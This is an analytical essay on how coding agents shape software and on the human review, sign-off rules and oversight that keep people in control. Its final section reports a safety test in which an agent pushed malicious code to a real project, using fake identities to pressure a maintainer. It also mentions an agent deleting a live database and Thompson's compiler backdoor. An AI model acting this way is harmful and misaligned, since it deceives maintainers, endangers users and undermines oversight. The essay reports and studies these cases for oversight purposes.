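The share of code that agents write is a poor measure of their control over software, if control means the ability to decide what software does and to change or stop it. An agent can write nearly all of a company's code without having permission to put it into production. An agent can also delete a live database without having written any of the code, as happened at PocketOS. The people who set agents' tasks, hold the passwords and approve the changes still have most of the control. But they can use it well only on software they understand, and agents now write code faster than people can read it.

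### How authors gain influence without merge rights

Whoever writes a program makes many small decisions that the request doesn't specify, such as what to do when a file is missing or which outside library to trust. A reviewer can object to these decisions only after the author has made them. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions found that people leave most such decisions to the agent.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence in this way even if no AI tried to take it from them. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought to function. That need limits how far they can depart from what people want, and it would disappear if AI replaced the labour. Deliberate control would weaken too,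 because strikers would lose their leverage and consumers without wages would have less to spend.

Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, but the mechanism also applies to a software team. The team deliberately controls its software through review. It has also had a second check because it needed programmers who understood the program, and they could notice a bad decision, argue about it or refuse to carry it out. If the team no longer needs them to write code, it can lose this check even if its review rules stay the same.

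Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken deliberate control as well. They think firms that insist on close oversight will fall behind firms that don't, and that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. The evidence from software companies is mixed. At the company that set out to double its merged pull requests, the share reviewed by people fell. But the companies Chen and Stratton studied responded to agents by having more of their employees review code.

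*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. In software, people could also regain influence while AI keeps improving. A few costly failures might persuade companies to restore review. Open-source projects already merged a much smaller share of agents' work without review in early 2026 than in mid-2025.

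A team's understanding of its program can fade without anyone noticing. Suppose somebody on the team knows every line at the start. Agents then replace a share r of the code each month, and reviewers come to know a share k of the new code. After t months, the share of the program that somebody on the team knows is

k + (1 − k)(1 − r)ᵗ

In a hypothetical case where agents replace 5% of a program's code each month and reviewers learn a third of the new code, the team knows about 53% of the program after two years. Teams had a similar problem before AI, when programmers left and their colleagues inherited the code. Agents can slow this loss of knowledge by explaining old code, but a team that needs an agent to explain what an agent wrote has no independent check on the explanation.

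Even a team that read every line of its source code couldn't be certain what its program does. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained why using the example of a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. He described altering a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. After using the altered source once, he could restore the original. The source code of the compiler and the login program looked innocent, but every new compiler still added the password.

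Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutinizing source code protects people from untrusted code, and that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote it. That advice is harder to follow when an agent wrote the code, because an agent has no reputation to lose, although the company that made it and the developer who submits its work do.

Thompson's lecture shows that reading source code isn't enough to rule out hidden code, but it doesn't show that reading is useless or that agents plant such code. A note on an annotated copy of the lecture cites a doctoral dissertation that describes a defence against this attack. The best-known method, from the computer scientist David A. Wheeler, uses an unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler differs from the final program, someone may have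 tampered with it. The method works because the second compiler has a different origin, and the same reasoning supports having someone other than the agent that wrote the code check it.

### Who can still refuse a change

The opposing argument is that writing code has never given anyone much control. Junior programmers write a lot of code but decide little about the product. Control belongs to whoever sets the task, holds the credentials, approves the change and can undo it. In the best-documented cases, we can name those people. Linus Torvalds decides what enters the main version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Sumner merged Bun's million new lines of code. Crane held the PocketOS access token, though he didn't know how much access it gave.

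Anthropic is a harder test, because Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to its code. Anthropic's amended registration statement sets out who controls the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. When the shares go on sale, a company formed by Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Claude has no vote, and Anthropic's leaders could immediately stop a training run or ban agents from a repository.

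But the right to ban Claude from the codebase gives Anthropic's leaders less control as the company relies more on it, because a ban would be more disruptive. According to Business Standard, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. If the company banned Claude from its codebase, its engineers would have to maintain far more code than they could have written by hand.

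Changes also become harder to undo over time. A team can often reverse yesterday's change in minutes, but hundreds of later changes may depend on one from six months ago. A change is therefore easiest to reverse just after it is merged, when the team has had the least time to see how the new code behaves.

Both arguments are partly right. People can keep firm control over individual changes, releases and passwords while losing much of their say over a program's design, which results from thousands of small decisions.

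### Where agents' code ends up

If agents' code went mainly into prototypes, even a very high share of all code would give them little influence over the software that society depends on. The programming language is a rough indication of what kind of software their code goes into. @IT reports that, in GitHub's 2026 data, AI was involved in about 40–44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, and about 21–34% in Java, C# and C++.

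Programmers use TypeScript mostly for web applications, and Python for data analysis and AI. Java and C# are common in the internal systems of banks and other large companies, and C++ in browsers, games and industrial equipment. AI's share therefore seems to be smaller in the languages of older, more established systems, though a fifth to a third is still substantial. Rust is an exception, because programmers use it for low-level software such as Bun.

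The difference appears in both new and older repositories, so it isn't only that agents work on newer projects. Among repositories created in 2026, TypeScript was the main language in 35% of those with signs of an agent and 24% of those without. Among older repositories, the figures were 27% and 17%. @IT suggests that developers who use agents tend to choose languages in which they can check the output more easily. It also reports that agents choose TypeScript most often when nobody specifies a language. This gives agents a small but clear influence through the code they write, since they choose the language when the developer doesn't.

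The gap between languages may be closing. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that agents' activity in public repositories grew fastest in C++ and C, where it roughly quadrupled between August and October. Such a large jump in two months could also come from a few very busy projects or a change in how Amplifying detects agents.

GitHub's figures by industry cover only a sample of public repositories. Agents opened about 9% of pull requests in construction, the highest share, and manufacturing came next. They opened under 3% in health care, agriculture, mining and administrative services, even though more than 40% of the repositories in those fields mention AI. These figures are weak evidence about the systems that run a hospital or a mine, because the owners of those systems mostly keep the code private.

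Of the visible agent work that Amplifying sampled and could assign to an industry, 36% was in AI and machine learning projects, 12% in developer tools and 6% in finance. Developer tools deserve disproportionate attention because a fault in a compiler or package installer can affect every program built with it.

The best evidence on widely used software comes from AI World's count, in which agents' share of pull requests had grown to 10% by May 2026. AI World took its million repositories, including Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and npm, which installs JavaScript packages, from a list by the Open Source Security Foundation. A million is a lot of repositories to call "critical", so the average may hide large differences between the most important projects and the rest.

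Human-authored pull requests in these projects also grew, from about 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, before falling for two months in a row after March. AI World calculates that agents would overtake people within a year at that pace, but says this seems unrealistic. It finds no sign of falling quality because projects rejected a smaller share of contributions than before, but a lower rejection rate could also mean that reviewers were less careful. Many of the important codebases have only one or two maintainers, and AI World describes these volunteers as fatigued.

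GitHub's totals also include many new repositories that matter much less, and they count a change to an abandoned experiment the same as a change to a program that encrypts bank connections. No published count seems to weight each change by how many people or programs depend on it. Such a count would measure agents' influence better than any of the current percentages.

### The kernel's rules

The Linux kernel runs on most of the world's servers and smartphones, and its developers have written rules for AI. Contributors sign off each change with a line certifying that they have the right to submit it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line, because only a person can legally give the certification. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

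An agent that looks for bugs must also try to reproduce any nontrivial bug it finds, then write a fix and test it. It must state anything it couldn't build or test, because maintainers (the people who look after parts of the kernel) waste too much time on unverified reports. It then leaves the result for a person to review, and must never send anything itself. Under these rules, agents can write the code, but people submit it and are responsible for it.

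It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the kernel's policy to a 2025 meeting of maintainers. They agreed that a person must be accountable for every change and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for an agreement, promised to document it but did not commit to enforcing it. Other projects are stricter. Gentoo, a version of Linux, bans AI contributions, and the operating system NetBSD requires written approval for them from its core developers.

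Linux kernel developers have had trouble enforcing disclosure of AI use. The documentation for version 7.0 asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, found only 31 commits with the tag in that version, and another 105 among well over 12,000 changes waiting for the next one. By the first test release of version 7.2, the number had reached 706, or about 5% of commits, according to a message on the kernel mailing list, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. The sender complained that many contributors ignored the rule, and argued that the project should either enforce it or drop it.

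The increase from 31 to 706 may reflect heavier use of AI, more honest disclosure or both. The true share in the kernel is probably above 5%. Tagging is voluntary in practice, and The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* notes that the guidelines exempt trivial uses.

The sign-off rule is more robust because it doesn't depend on detecting AI. A person has to sign each change, and a maintainer has to accept it, whether or not AI wrote the code. A contributor can still sign code they haven't read, but maintainers are likely to remember who sent them bad work.

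The rule also needs enough people to carry it out. According to The Next Web, the kernel's guidelines describe reviewers' and maintainers' time as scarce. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* questions whether a few trusted people reading and testing the code can handle large numbers of AI-generated fixes indefinitely. GitHub has compared low-quality AI contributions to a denial-of-service attack on human attention, according to @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026). Some maintainers have begun using AI to sort incoming reports and find duplicates, which leaves them more time for decisions that need a person.

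### From 40% to 5%

A rough calculation shows how much the share of changes that agents start can differ from the share that nobody reviews. The estimate is only illustrative because the share of pull requests that agents start and the merge rates cover all of GitHub, while the review rates come from samples of public projects.

Of 100 pull requests, suppose agents start 40 and people start 60. Developers merge 90% of the agents' pull requests and 86% of the others, which gives 36 merged changes from agents and 51.6 from people. Agents then account for 41% of the merged changes. In general, if agents start a share a of pull requests, the merge rates for agents and people are m and h, and a share u of agents' merged changes has no human review, then the share of all merged changes that agents started and nobody reviewed is

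a·m·u / [a·m + (1 − a)·h]

If u is 12%, the rate Agarwal and colleagues found for February 2026, unreviewed changes by agents make up 5% of all changes. If u is 50%, roughly the rate in mid-2025, they make up 21%. Of people's own changes, 14% went unreviewed, which is another 8% of the total. At the February rates, unreviewed changes by people would therefore outnumber those by agents.

In the 12% figure, any comment by a person counts as review, even one from the developer who gave the agent its task. Amplifying counts only review by a person other than the pull request's author. It found no such review on 56% of 268 sampled agent pull requests, all merged in August in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. The sample is small but more recent than Agarwal's data.

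Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a page of statistics about that agent, gives a much higher figure. Between the end of August and late October, 96.3% of Claude Code's merged public pull requests had no record of review by a person or a bot. This count includes personal projects, which often have no second person to review changes.

| Rate of agents' merged changes without review | What counts as review | Share of all merged changes |
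|---|---|---|
| 12% (February 2026) | Any human review or comment | 5% |
| 50% (about mid-2025) | Any human review or comment | 21% |
| 56% (August 2026) | Review by a person other than the author | 23% |
| 96.3% (autumn 2026, Claude Code only) | Any formal review, including by bots | 40% |

The last row is the least reliable because it applies Claude Code's rate to every agent. The same 40% of pull requests can mean that from 5% to 40% of merged changes came from agents and had no review, depending on the projects and the definition.

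The stricter definition also makes human work look less well supervised. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 52% of people's changes had no independent reviewer. By the same arithmetic, those changes would make up about 31% of all merged changes, more than the 23% from agents.

The review rate affects the estimate more than agents' share does. If agents started 60 of the 100 pull requests and people still left 12% of those merged unreviewed, the unreviewed share would rise from 5% to 7%. If people left 50% unreviewed instead of 12% and agents' share stayed the same, it would rise to 21%. A company that wants to limit how much agent-written code enters unread should therefore watch its review rate more closely than its percentage of AI-written code.

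### One agent in many projects

Many projects may now depend on the same few models. Of the 225.8 million units of public output that Amplifying can attribute to agents, 83% come from Claude Code. Its index counts commits for most agents but pull requests for Codex. One pull request can contain many commits, so the 83% figure could exaggerate Claude Code's lead.

Counting only pull requests gives a similar result. In the week of 23 November, Amplifying found about 1.9 million with Claude Code's mark, 286,000 from Codex, 107,000 from Cursor and 15,000 from Devin. Claude Code's share of those four is 82%. Amplifying counted only 170 pull requests from Copilot's agent and nine from Jules that week, far below their earlier levels, probably because its detection failed.

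Claude Code probably does less than 80% of all agents' work, perhaps much less. It marks its work by default and some of its competitors don't, so counts are likely to miss more of theirs.

Copilot's users work with a wider range of models. In September 2026, no model received 25% or more of their requests, according to @IT. Paying users chose among 47 models, up from 29 in May, and 61% of users who picked their own models used more than one. But Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 count as three models, even though they come from the same company and probably share some weaknesses.

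Suppose Claude Code makes the same security mistake in one of every 1,000 pull requests. At its November volume and recent merge rate of 91%, about 1,700 copies of that mistake would enter public projects each week. Human programmers writing the same number of pull requests might make as many mistakes, but probably more varied ones. An attacker who learned to exploit one copy could search for the rest. Defenders could search for them too, and Anthropic could correct the model for everyone at once, but the correction wouldn't repair code already merged.

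This concentration gives influence to the company that makes a model as well as to the model itself. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it changed how much most of its new users' agents could do without asking for permission. Users can change the setting, but many people never change defaults. The vendor therefore has some control over software in projects where it has no right to merge code.

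### Code that builds the next model

Concentration matters most at the AI laboratories, where agents write code that helps produce the next agents. The prospectus describes Claude running experiments, producing training data, automating evaluations and safety audits, and writing and reviewing code. Anthropic calls this process "closing the loop", according to Infobae, and says it has reduced the computing power needed to train and run its models.

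Thompson's alteration to his compiler survived in each new compiler even though the source code no longer contained it. Similarly, a flaw in training data that Claude produced could affect the next model, which would then help produce data for the one after that, and reading the current code wouldn't reveal the cause. But training doesn't copy a model exactly, and an accidental flaw might not survive as Thompson's deliberate one did. The prospectus gives no example of a flaw passing between models this way.

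Monitoring has a related weakness. If Claude helps write the training code and also automates the tests and safety audits, the same blind spot could affect all of them. Directors with the authority to stop a model would then be relying on incomplete evidence and might not learn that they should stop it.

Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects AI could soon speed up the company's progress enough to meet the definition of dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. This estimate depends on models Anthropic hasn't built yet. The company also warns that the data it uses to measure the pace of development arrive late, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened.

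Anthropic doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. It is considering changing the policy to keep people in charge. The company is probably sincere, since the admission could put off investors. But the plan depends on people understanding work they increasingly delegate to Claude, and each task they delegate makes that harder.

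### A maintainer refuses malicious code

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security test in the summer of 2026 in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

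Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and given the agents access to the open internet, and it doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Because these conditions were unusual, the figures don't measure how often an ordinary coding agent would do anything similar.

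The incident is good evidence that the right to merge still matters. The agent could write the code and invent people to praise it, but it couldn't merge the change without the maintainer's consent. It failed to change the maintainer's mind, and writing more code wouldn't have helped.

It is also evidence that this protection can be fragile. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026), security specialists warn against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

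If a maintainer spots 95% of such attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Adding a second reviewer who is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes lowers that chance to about 5%. But the same story could fool both reviewers, and many important open-source projects have only one maintainer.
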